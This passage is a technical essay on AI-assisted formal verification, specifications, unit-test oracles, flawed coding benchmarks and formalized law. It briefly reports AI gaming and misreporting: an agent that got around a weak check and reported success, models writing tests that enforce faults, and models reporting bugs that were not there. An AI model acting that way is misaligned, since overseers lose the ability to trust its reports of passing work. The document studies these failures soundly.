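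Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flaws. In 34 of the 81 flawed tasks, Claude still wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. It did so in 13 of the 17 tasks where the type of error suggested that the specification was too weak, and in 21 of the other 64. As with `total >= n`, a proof can succeed even when the specification is wrong. Comparing each reference with a second, separately written specification revealed far more of the errors.

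Claude's drafts seem to have been much better than the references. After the researchers gave Claude guidelines for writing specifications, it compared its 161 drafts with the references and found errors in only 2 of the drafts. However, Claude was judging its own work, and the CLEVER team didn't review the drafts. Claude's later attempts to write programs also revealed a few flawed drafts that the comparison had missed. These were small tasks with public descriptions, but on such tasks a current model may already write specifications more accurately than people do.

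### When two readings are both defensible

In another 13 tasks the reference was sound, but none of Claude's drafts matched it. In some tasks, for instance, the program must return the list items that meet a condition, but the description doesn't specify whether they should stay in their original order. The reference accepted any order, while Claude's specification required the original one. Both readings are sensible, but they can't be proved equivalent, so CLEVER counts the draft as a failure. Most such differences involved unusual inputs that the description hadn't mentioned, such as an empty list or a negative number.

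Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of each of the 105 tasks where it hadn't yet matched the reference specification using their guidelines. It wrote 290 specifications, and only 15, covering 11 tasks, were equivalent to the reference. Many of the references for the other tasks were wrong, so a correct reading couldn't match them.

Passing the comparison isn't proof of a good specification either. In three cases, an agent's draft matched a flawed reference because it contained the same error. The form of the test also allows empty matches. If *P* and *Q* are the two specifications, the model has to prove that for every program *f*:

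(*f* meets *P* on every input) if and only if (*f* meets *Q* on every input)

If no program can meet either *P* or *Q*, both sides are false for every *f*, so the statement is true even if their requirements differ. Claude proved two such equivalences. Comparing the specifications separately for each input would remove this loophole, as would requiring a program that meets each of them.

Claude wrote a specification that the agents judged reasonable, and a program that provably met it, for 151 of the 161 tasks, but for only 60 when the specification also had to match CLEVER's reference. Sosso and colleagues recommend first settling what the description means, by having a model list the possible readings and making the description more precise until only one remains. An expert who commissions a specification can do this directly. Answering "does the order matter?" takes much less time than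 noticing in a page of Lean that the model has assumed an answer.

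## One safety property proved for many programs

Some requirements leave little room for interpretation. Nobody wants a program to crash or write over memory it shouldn't touch, whatever the program is for. Computer scientists call such a requirement a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. An expert can state it once and apply it to many unrelated programs without learning what each one does. This form of specification takes the least work per program because experts only have to write and review it once.

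### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests that already existed. A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library. A tool called a fuzzer runs it repeatedly on semi-random inputs and reports any that cause trouble. For a library that reads documents, the test might be as short as this:

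```
int fuzz_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_document(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer checks only for crashes, memory errors and violations of assertions, the conditions that programmers write into the code and expect always to hold. It can therefore try millions of inputs without anyone working out the right result for each. This is still a tiny sample, because there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs of just eight bytes. A fuzzer that tried a million a second would need more than 580,000 years to try them all.

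The theorem covers every input instead of a sample. Roughly, it is:

*For every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

Claude produced no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz tests, or "entry points", in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The tests came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so nobody had to write a new description of each library.

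The proofs are about machine code, the instructions that a processor runs, rather than source code. They therefore need a mathematical model of the machine that describes what each instruction does and how Linux responds to the program. As Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, one such model serves programs in every language, and a compiler bug can't undermine the result because the proof is about the compiler's output.

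The work on the machine model also happens only once. If experts spent, for illustration, 1,000 hours reviewing the model, that would average about four hours for each of the 239 entry points, and less as more were added.

### The size of the proofs and the bugs they exposed

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET's news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. That ratio would once have made the project impractical, but it matters much less now because Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

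The theorem can't be proved for a program with a bug that violates it, so the proof attempts also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

Where Claude had to fix a program first, the theorem holds only for the fixed version, so people running the old version get no guarantee. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of the programs Claude couldn't prove and some of the components the proofs rely on. It has invited others to check them.

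### What a no-crash theorem leaves out

A library that ignored its input and exited immediately would satisfy the theorem, as would a login system that accepted any password. The theorem requires more only where the fuzz test or the library contains a stronger assertion, for example that decompressing compressed data gives back the original.

Bugs of this sort are called logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines them as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Because the rules are implicit, somebody has to write them down before anyone can prove that a program follows them.

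The theorem also covers only the code that the fuzz test reaches, and only as the test uses it. The release notes for the compression library zlib, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, describe a bug that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. To trigger it, a program must read a header with an invalid setting, call one of two functions that reset or resynchronise the decompressor, and then ask for a copy of its recent data. If a test only decompressed data, a no-crash theorem about that test would be true even with this bug present. The notes credit Theorem with reporting the bug but don't mention whether it came from the project with Anthropic.

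The alternative is to verify each function separately, for any caller, but this requires many more specifications. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) did this for parts of another compression library in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. AI agents proved 22 theorems about the library's functions over 1,595 sessions, while people kept control of the models and specifications. Each function needed its own contract stating what its callers must provide, and the guarantees hold only if callers meet those contracts.

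Finally, the modelled machine differs from the ones people use. The model has a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor, and each program is statically linked, so it contains all the library code it needs. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically, loading shared code when the program starts. Most people also use glibc, a more complicated standard C library than the one in the proofs. A mistake in a library's source code will often show up on both kinds of machine, so the proofs are good evidence about the versions people run. But they don't rule out a bug that the x86 compiler introduces or one that depends on the timing of two threads.

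The security firm Zellic is trying to close part of this gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder the real setting is. A routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the simpler library on RISC-V, four of them jumps. The version that glibc selects on Zellic's x86 processor takes 316, with 45 jumps. Zellic has a proof that covers a complete run of a small glibc program, but it assumes a specific processor and still excludes threads and dynamic linking. The theorem also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before its own code begins.

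The model may also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that verifying the xv6 kernel exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the RISC-V model that the proof relied on. But an error that let code work on the modelled processor when it would fail on a real one could easily go unnoticed, because it would make the proofs easier.

### Proving that a program does its job

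Functional correctness means that a program produces the right results. Proving it requires a specification written for that program, and there are usually several to choose from. For lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib, the round-trip theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The project by Anthropic and Theorem also included a correctness proof showing that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. The table shows what each property would allow on its own.

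| Property | A bad decompressor that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Never crashes on any input under 64 MB | One that exits without decompressing anything |
| Returns the original data after compression | One that can't read files from any other compressor, or crashes on a damaged file |
| Follows the published format | One that takes a day to open a small file |

An organisation that depends on a compression library would want both the round-trip theorem and the no-crash theorem, because each guarantees something the other doesn't. The round-trip theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send something else. The no-crash theorem covers whatever an attacker might send but places no condition on the output.

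Specifications of what a program should do can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. The theorems cover properties such as forward secrecy, which means that stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those lines include a model of the ARM processor, which other projects could reuse, but the definitions of Signal's security are specific to Signal. At the illustrative rate of 100 lines an hour used earlier for mathematical definitions, reading all 26,000 would take about 260 hours. That much reading is reasonable for an app so many people rely on, but few libraries in OSS-Fuzz would justify it.

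Correctness is easier to specify when an older version of the program defines the right answer. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads Rocq code and generates a theorem that any valid translation into Lean must satisfy. AI models then produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook, with no specification written by hand. The method can be applied to other code, but only when the goal is to reproduce existing code, including its mistakes.

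### Where bugs turn up in verified software

People have found bugs in verified programs, but mostly outside what the proofs cover. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that run across several computers. They found 16 bugs, mostly where verified code met unverified code, and none in the protocols that the proofs covered. An earlier study of the verified C compiler CompCert found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

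A test of lean-zip suggests that this also holds for software that AI has written and verified. For the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then told the agent to attack it. The agent ran about 106 million fuzzing attempts over 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but found two bugs elsewhere.

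One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. That code read the size of a compressed file from the archive's header and tried to reserve that much memory without checking that the file was really that large. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes was enough to crash the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. Computers store such numbers in 64 bits, so they wrap around to zero at 2<sup>64</sup>. If an archive listed a size of 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program read the file into a 23-byte space. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this bug. lean-zip's proofs couldn't have revealed it because they assume the runtime works.

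Trying to prove that the compiled program never crashes would have exposed both bugs, if the program's entry point opened ZIP archives. The proof would have had to cover the archive reader and the runtime, because both are part of the machine code. This general property covers less of what lean-zip is meant to do, but more of the code it runs.

Other bugs have come from the specification. Philipp's agents discharged 49,280 proof obligations, but a routine that derives encryption keys met all of its obligations with parts in the wrong order. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), in which AI agents built verified programs to check the answers of automatic solvers, describes a subtler failure. Two trusted components read the same text, and a false proof got through where they met. An independent review found the problem after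 the agents' own tests had missed it. No person had read the trusted components that parse the text.

Fuzzing is a low-effort way to look for such problems. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified program that checks proofs inside the Linux kernel. The program never crashed, hung or leaked memory when tested on about 64 million deliberately corrupted proofs. The same inputs exposed at least five bugs in another checker. Fuzzing tests the assumptions behind Keel's proof, rather than adding to the proof itself. For example, it tests whether the compiled C code behaves as the proof's model of C predicts.

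### Has the bottleneck moved to modelling?

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with these tasks. Its *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*, for example, describes a pipeline that grew out of work with the Ethereum Foundation. The firm therefore has a commercial interest in the argument, but Kleppmann, who sells no such service, expected the same shift.

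Their first concern is that a model may not match the program. Researchers asked Claude to write a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft method to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real software.

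Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating programs into models by fixed rules, so that correcting a rule fixes every translation that used it. A lighter alternative is to run the model and the program on the same inputs and compare the results. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) does this for the program that runs most Python code. Claude Opus 5.5 copies each function into Lean, and before any proof work starts, tests compare the copy's results with the original's on tens of thousands of inputs. The project has accepted 4,071 functions and produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

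These comparisons still cover only samples. In the project with Theorem, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of the language. On 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter matched real Python 99.95% of the time. The two differed on roughly 850 programs, all of them known edge cases according to OpenNET.

The second concern is that the specification may not match what people want. Before a prover can start on a queue that several threads share, someone has to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived and what should happen if memory runs out.

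The no-crash proofs largely avoid both problems. They are about the machine code itself, so the only model to check is the one of the machine and operating system, and almost everyone would agree that a library shouldn't crash. Tolmach and Klaus's argument applies much more strongly to functional correctness, where each program needs its own specification and sometimes its own model.

Even for general properties, Keles considers the trusted part "still huge", because it includes models of the processor and Linux. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved of which program. When verification took years, readers could reasonably assume that the seL4 or CompCert teams hadn't proved something trivial, because their reputations were at stake and other experts examined their work. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount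 of "verified" software a thousandfold, far more than those experts could examine.

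## Unit tests as judges of correctness

Most programs have no formal specification, but many have unit tests, which serve as the specification in practice. Developers treat AI-written code as correct if it passes these tests, and language models increasingly write the tests too.

A computer can easily generate millions of unit test inputs at random. The correct results, called oracles, are harder to produce because somebody has to know what the program should do. Computer scientists call this the test oracle problem. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), a research review, explains that an oracle has to capture the intended design, which may differ from what the code does. The fuzz tests that Anthropic turned into theorems mostly avoid the problem, because a crash is wrong whatever the input.

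### Running code and judging it

Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery, except that orders of £50 or more are free. A programmer writes this function:

```
def delivery_fee(order_total):
    if order_total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The comparison should be `>=`, so a customer who spends exactly £50 wrongly pays £5. The table shows how four possible tests behave on this code and on a corrected version. The names for the types come from *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026).

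| Test | Faulty code | Corrected code | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fee on £80 is £0 | passes | passes | weak |
| The fee on £50 is £0 | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| The fee on £50 is £5 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| The fee on £20 is £0 | fails | fails | invalid |

A model given only the code could easily write the third test. Because 50 is not greater than 50, the function returns 5, so the model writes a test that expects 5. The test passes, so nobody gets a warning. If someone later fixes the bug, the test fails on the corrected code, and a developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

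The usual measures of test quality don't detect this. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. The first and third tests together run every line, so they score 100%. A mutation score is the share of altered programs, or mutants, on which at least one test fails. This is a better measure because a test must check a result to detect a change in it. But a common alteration replaces `>` with `>=`, which here corrects the program. The third test fails on the corrected program, which raises its score. Like the completeness scores for drafted specifications, a mutation score measures how closely the tests describe the existing code, whether or not that code is right.

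### How often model-written tests protect a fault

Charoosaei and colleagues measured what happens when developers accept model-written tests without checking them. They inserted 60,780 small faults into code from 145 pull requests in three Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas), then studied the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. For each of these faults, a model received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it. The model then wrote a test and had up to six rounds to make the test pass and cover the changed lines.

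Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest were weak or invalid. The second range overstates how well current tools do, because they keep only tests that pass on the existing code and so discard every test that reveals a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests in order to count them.

These rates apply only to code that already contains a fault, and the faults were artificial. But after several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code. The team also simulated a codebase that collects such faults over time. At the end, tests in SciPy still enforced 20 of an average of 23 faults. Across the three projects, the developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the accumulated faults. Such faults add to *m*, the hours for later repairs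 in the earlier formula, and someone who never saw the original change may have to make those repairs.

Tests can also miss faults without treating the faulty behavior as correct. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier study of small functions in which writing tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%. Most faulty programs passed whether or not the tests were written from faulty code.

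### Writing tests from the description instead

An obvious remedy is to hide the code from the model and give it only a description of what the program should do. Few tools work this way. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) examined 20 ways of using models to write oracles. Of these, 60% supply the code of the function under test, 30% supply a specification and 20% supply documentation.

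The evidence for writing test oracles from requirements is encouraging but limited. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) took ten real bugs from a Java library and had five language models write oracles from a plain-English requirement for each. The oracles matched the requirements more closely than they matched the program under test. However, the researchers based each requirement on the developers' fix for the bug, so it covered exactly the behaviour that mattered, which an ordinary description might not mention.

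It also helps to separate a test's input from its expected result. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps an existing test's input and has a model write the expected result from the description, without the faulty code in the prompt. The code can then help to find interesting inputs, such as £50 in the delivery example, without influencing the expected result. This takes little of an expert's time if a good description already exists.

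A model with too little information has to guess, and its tests may then reject correct code. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) found this in a handful of tests by two older models, which were given only the opening lines of each test. Descriptions can also be ambiguous. Lahiri's example is a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that appears twice. A test can encode only one reading, and only the person who made the request knows which is right.

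### Flawed tests written by people

Tests written by people also contain errors, even after extensive review. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, the source of the problems whose AI-written solutions METR's maintainers reviewed. The benchmark gives a model a bug report or feature request from an open-source project, then grades the model's code with hidden tests from the change that developers made. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

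OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests enforce details of one particular solution | 35.5% | They import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
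| The tests check for extra behaviour | 18.8% | They cover three bugs, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

Both main types of flawed test are too strict, so correct programs fail. The audit deliberately chose difficult problems, where flaws are more likely. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 or so flawed ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark, a high rate for a set that had already taken more than 5,000 individual reviews to assemble.

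Over-strict tests can also reward recall instead of coding ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each one and judged 249 broken, while AI agents and a researcher, working separately, counted 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the most common problem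 in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The leading models pass 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, since the sound tasks make up only 70%. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes, and others may be memorized solutions.

OpenAI says many of the over-strict tests are that way because developers wrote them to check one specific change, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. An organisation that reuses its existing tests as a specification for AI-written code is likely to have the same problem. Someone would have to separate the tests' real requirements from incidental details of the original program.

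### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR's *Research Update* (2025) raised the concern that test scores will overstate how useful AI systems are if the systems do much better on work that a computer can grade. METR's later study supports this. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human-written changes, METR found that success rates were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when tests did. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

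Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, and better tests could have caught these. Others had poor code quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Few people would try to write a unit test for code quality, so assessing it is part of *u*, the judging that a specification leaves to people. Code quality may account for a growing share of rejections. METR reports that the main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus was that attempts which would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

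METR found less evidence of over-strict tests than OpenAI did. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. The findings are compatible because OpenAI counted flawed tests, while METR counted correct changes that the tests rejected, and an over-strict test still gives the right result when the change is wrong.

The 24-point gap is probably not a good estimate for current models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each model had one attempt with no reviewer feedback. The tasks were also small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

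### General rules as oracles

Property-based testing reduces the oracle problem by replacing many expected results with one rule. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a bug-finding agent based on Claude. The agent looks for rules in a program's documentation, comments and function names, then tests them on generated inputs. Among other bugs, it found that a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative numbers when drawing from the Wald distribution, which contains only positive numbers. That rule comes from mathematics, so the bug in the code couldn't make it wrong.

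Other rules depend on what the code's developers intended. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports the older Julian calendar. Maaz and colleagues conclude that when code relies on an unstated assumption, only its maintainers can decide which property is correct.

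The main work for experts is sorting real bugs from false alarms. On more than 100 Python packages, the agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and found that 56% were valid and 32% were both valid and worth reporting. They then had Claude rank all the reports, and among the top-scoring ones, 86% were valid and 81% were worth reporting. In a later phase, expert reviewers spent an average of an hour on each bug. At that rate, finding one bug worth reporting would take about three hours without the ranking and an hour and a quarter with it.

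### A slow program as the oracle

For some programs, a second program can supply the right answers. The programmer writes a simple, slow version, runs both versions on many generated inputs and investigates any difference. De Moura suggests proving that the fast version always matches the slow one, which takes more work. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) calls comparison with a known right answer by far the most important technique for testing algorithms.

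The post discusses a bug in an older version of Rust's library for matching text patterns. Given the pattern `.abb|b` and the text "zabb", the library returned only the final "b" when it should have matched the whole text. The bug causes no crash, and another programmer's fuzzer missed it because it had no oracle to check whether the output was correct. A fuzzer that matklad wrote found a different bug first, then this one. Matklad already knew which bug to look for, and acknowledges that this makes the result weak evidence of how well the technique works in general.

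The expert has to write or check the slow program once. After that, comparing it with the fast version takes no expert time, however many inputs are used or however ingenious the fast version becomes. For well-defined calculations, this is one of the best ways to keep checking effort flat. It doesn't help when nobody can write even a slow version that is clearly right, and it won't catch a mistake that both versions share, as may happen when a model writes both from the same ambiguous request.

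### Several test sets and the value of disagreement

Another option is to have several people or models write tests separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each set of tests accepts 10% of faulty programs and rejects 10% of correct ones, and that the sets make their mistakes independently. The result depends on how an organisation combines them:

| Rule for accepting a program | Faulty programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
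|---|---|---|
| Pass one set | 10% | 10% |
| Pass all three sets | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Pass at least two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring a program to pass every test set nearly eliminates false acceptance, but more than a quarter of correct programs then fail. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error. These gains depend on the test sets having independent errors, and three models that read the same faulty code or the same vague sentence will often make the same mistake. Even with three separate expert reviews of each SWE-bench problem, dozens of flawed problems got through.

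A model can also write many programs and many tests for one task, run every program on every test, and keep the largest group of programs that pass the same tests. This takes no expert time, but it relies on correct programs agreeing and wrong ones failing in different ways. It fails when most of the programs misread the task in the same way, as they might with an ambiguous instruction like "remove duplicates".

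Disagreement between programs is often useful to an expert because it shows where a decision is needed. Lahiri describes a system called TiCoder, which looks for inputs on which a model's candidate programs give different results and has the user decide which behavior is right. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", the user decides whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated AI-written code 84% of the time with this help and 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but answering a few yes-or-no questions takes so little time that the method could be worthwhile even for one-off tasks that don't justify writing a full specification.

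The user's answers can also help to check a formal specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had models write Dafny specifications for 110 programs that already had tests. Dafny checks each test using only the function's precondition and postcondition, so a test fails if the postcondition is too loose to determine the expected result. For example, one function returns an item's position in a list, or −1 if the item is absent. A draft that places no condition on results that aren't positions in the list would also allow −7, so Dafny can't prove the test that requires −1. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that passed for 98.2% of the programs within eight rounds of repairs. However, a wrong expected result in a test would push the model towards a wrong specification.

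### Bugs with no general oracle

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) gives "every voter can only vote once" as an example of a rule specific to one program. A voting system that breaks this rule has a logic bug but may run without visible error. Because such rules differ from program to program, no single oracle can detect all logic bugs.

In December 2026, Anthropic published a study of four ways to find logic bugs with language models. The researchers tested the methods on known bugs and then searched for new ones. The simplest methods worked best. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the new bugs were in macOS, the Rust compiler, eBPF (a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel) and Caliptra, a security component for computer chips. Models can therefore infer enough of a program's unwritten rules to find real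 violations, even in software that experts have examined closely.

Without an oracle, somebody has to confirm that each reported bug is real. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had several models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them with no outside check. The models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. They often kept adding and removing the same change. If an expert has to settle every report, the expert's hours rise with the number of reports.

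The expert can limit this by writing the rule behind each confirmed bug as a test or property that a machine can check from then on. When a bug escapes a fuzzer, matklad recommends improving the fuzzer until it can find that bug and related ones, and only then fixing the bug.

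## Formalizing expert judgment outside mathematics and software

Lawyers, doctors and officials also apply the same rules to many cases. In principle, they could save time as programmers do, by writing a rule once in a formal language and letting a machine apply it. But their rules usually come from texts written for people, which use words like "reasonable", rely on shared knowledge and leave some questions for a court. The strategy works best where the text already describes a calculation.

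### Tax and benefit law

Tax law is well suited to formalization. *Machina Pauliana* (2026), a paper on Dutch insolvency law, notes that tax rules are more like calculations and contain fewer open-textured terms (words that take judgment to apply to a new case). *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) introduced a programming language for such laws. Each paragraph of the law appears next to the code that implements it, so a lawyer can compare the two.

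Catala's main innovation is its treatment of exceptions. For example, Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home leave the profit out of their taxable income. One paragraph caps the excluded amount at $250,000. The next raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and a later one removes the benefit from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer would usually have to put the exceptions first, but Catala code can follow the order of the statute and mark each exception to an earlier rule where it appears. If two conflicting rules apply and neither has priority, the program reports an error.

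In the Catala project, a programmer writes the code with a lawyer alongside. Merigoux and colleagues don't expect lawyers to write it themselves, but the project's plan is for lawyers to review it and certify that it is correct. Merigoux (2022) reports that formalizing French housing benefits, which take up 106 pages of law, took 50 hours of paired programming and 120 hours of legal research and other programming. That is about two person-hours per page if the paired hours count twice.

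The French tax code is about 3,500 pages long, so formalizing all of it at the same rate would take one person four or five years. That is very little work for rules that apply to millions of households, so expert hours could stay nearly flat as the number of cases grows. Amendments would add to *m*, the repair hours, every year. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the French public finance administration has already used Catala for parts of its tax law.

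The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. Merigoux and colleagues translated the rules for French family benefits into code, and their results matched the government's online calculator in every case they could compare. They then read the calculator's source code and found that it wrongly applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, whom the law exempts.

A small experiment suggests that reviewers can miss errors even in readable code. Eighteen law students with no programming experience read a Catala version of part of Section 121. The team had deliberately replaced a "≤" with a "≥" in the code. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law, but five of them had missed the bug. The team found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction. The students were also French and unfamiliar with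 US tax law.

Language models can reduce the writing time. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tested how well models translate French law into Catala. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), GPT-4.1 scored 88.8% for valid syntax in that test. The benchmark's other measures compare the output with a human translation, and a close match can still contain a serious error. In one example, the human version of a housing-benefit rule stops applying on 1 October 2023, but a model's version continues until 31 December. The two texts are almost identical, yet an office using the model's version would apply an expired rule for three months.

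### When the law has more than one reading

Writing law as code also forces the programmer to make choices that the law leaves open. *Rules, Computation and Politics* examined such choices in French housing benefits by recreating the calculation and interviewing the officials who write the rules. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites a study of the Australian Copyright Act in which legally trained people wrote different code for the same provisions unless they first agreed on the key terms.

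If the person who interprets a law also writes the test answers, a program can score well by repeating that person's mistakes. Bae avoided this by comparing a coded rule with 10,901 annual disclosures in which Korean companies stated whether they were small or medium enterprises. A rule based only on the main text of the law agreed with 83–86% of the disclosures. Adding a transitional provision that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, even if they exceeded new size limits, raised agreement to 89–90%.

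Lawyers can read part of that provision in two ways, and the two readings gave different answers for 189 of the disclosures. Bae's reading matched 130 of those. This is good evidence of how companies apply the rule, but it doesn't show what the law means, because many companies could be making the same mistake.

Some legal standards cannot be coded at all. German hospitals must expect to perform a minimum number of certain procedures, and insurers can challenge a hospital's forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". A program can count procedures, but a person still has to judge whether the doubts are justified. In Bae's data, the share of hospital sites that fell below the minimum but kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%.

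In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) offer a way to find the disputed points. They had nine language models turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions. A solver then searched for every combination of answers for which two trees produced different results, and another model turned selected combinations into short scenarios for a lawyer to read.

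For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans an AI system that categorises people by race from biometric data for law enforcement. Legal commentators disagree too. A lawyer can use such a scenario to choose a reading for an organisation, but a court may later choose the other one. In software, by contrast, the person who asked for a program can usually settle what it should do.

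### Two readings of the rules for clinical trials

Models can also disagree because one of them misread the text. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate such mistakes from real ambiguity. The study used the eligibility rules of 96 clinical trials, but only the conditions that reduce to numbers, such as limits on age or body mass index (BMI).

Two models read each document separately. The Specifier turned the rules into a Dafny specification, and the Implementer wrote a program to decide whether a patient was eligible. The Implementer received the Specifier's variable names but not the Specifier's limits. The study counted the two as agreeing if Dafny could prove on the first attempt that the program always gave the same answer as the specification.

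The models received different instructions:

- The Specifier's prompt was literal. It told the model to keep each limit exactly as written and not to infer limits that the text didn't state.
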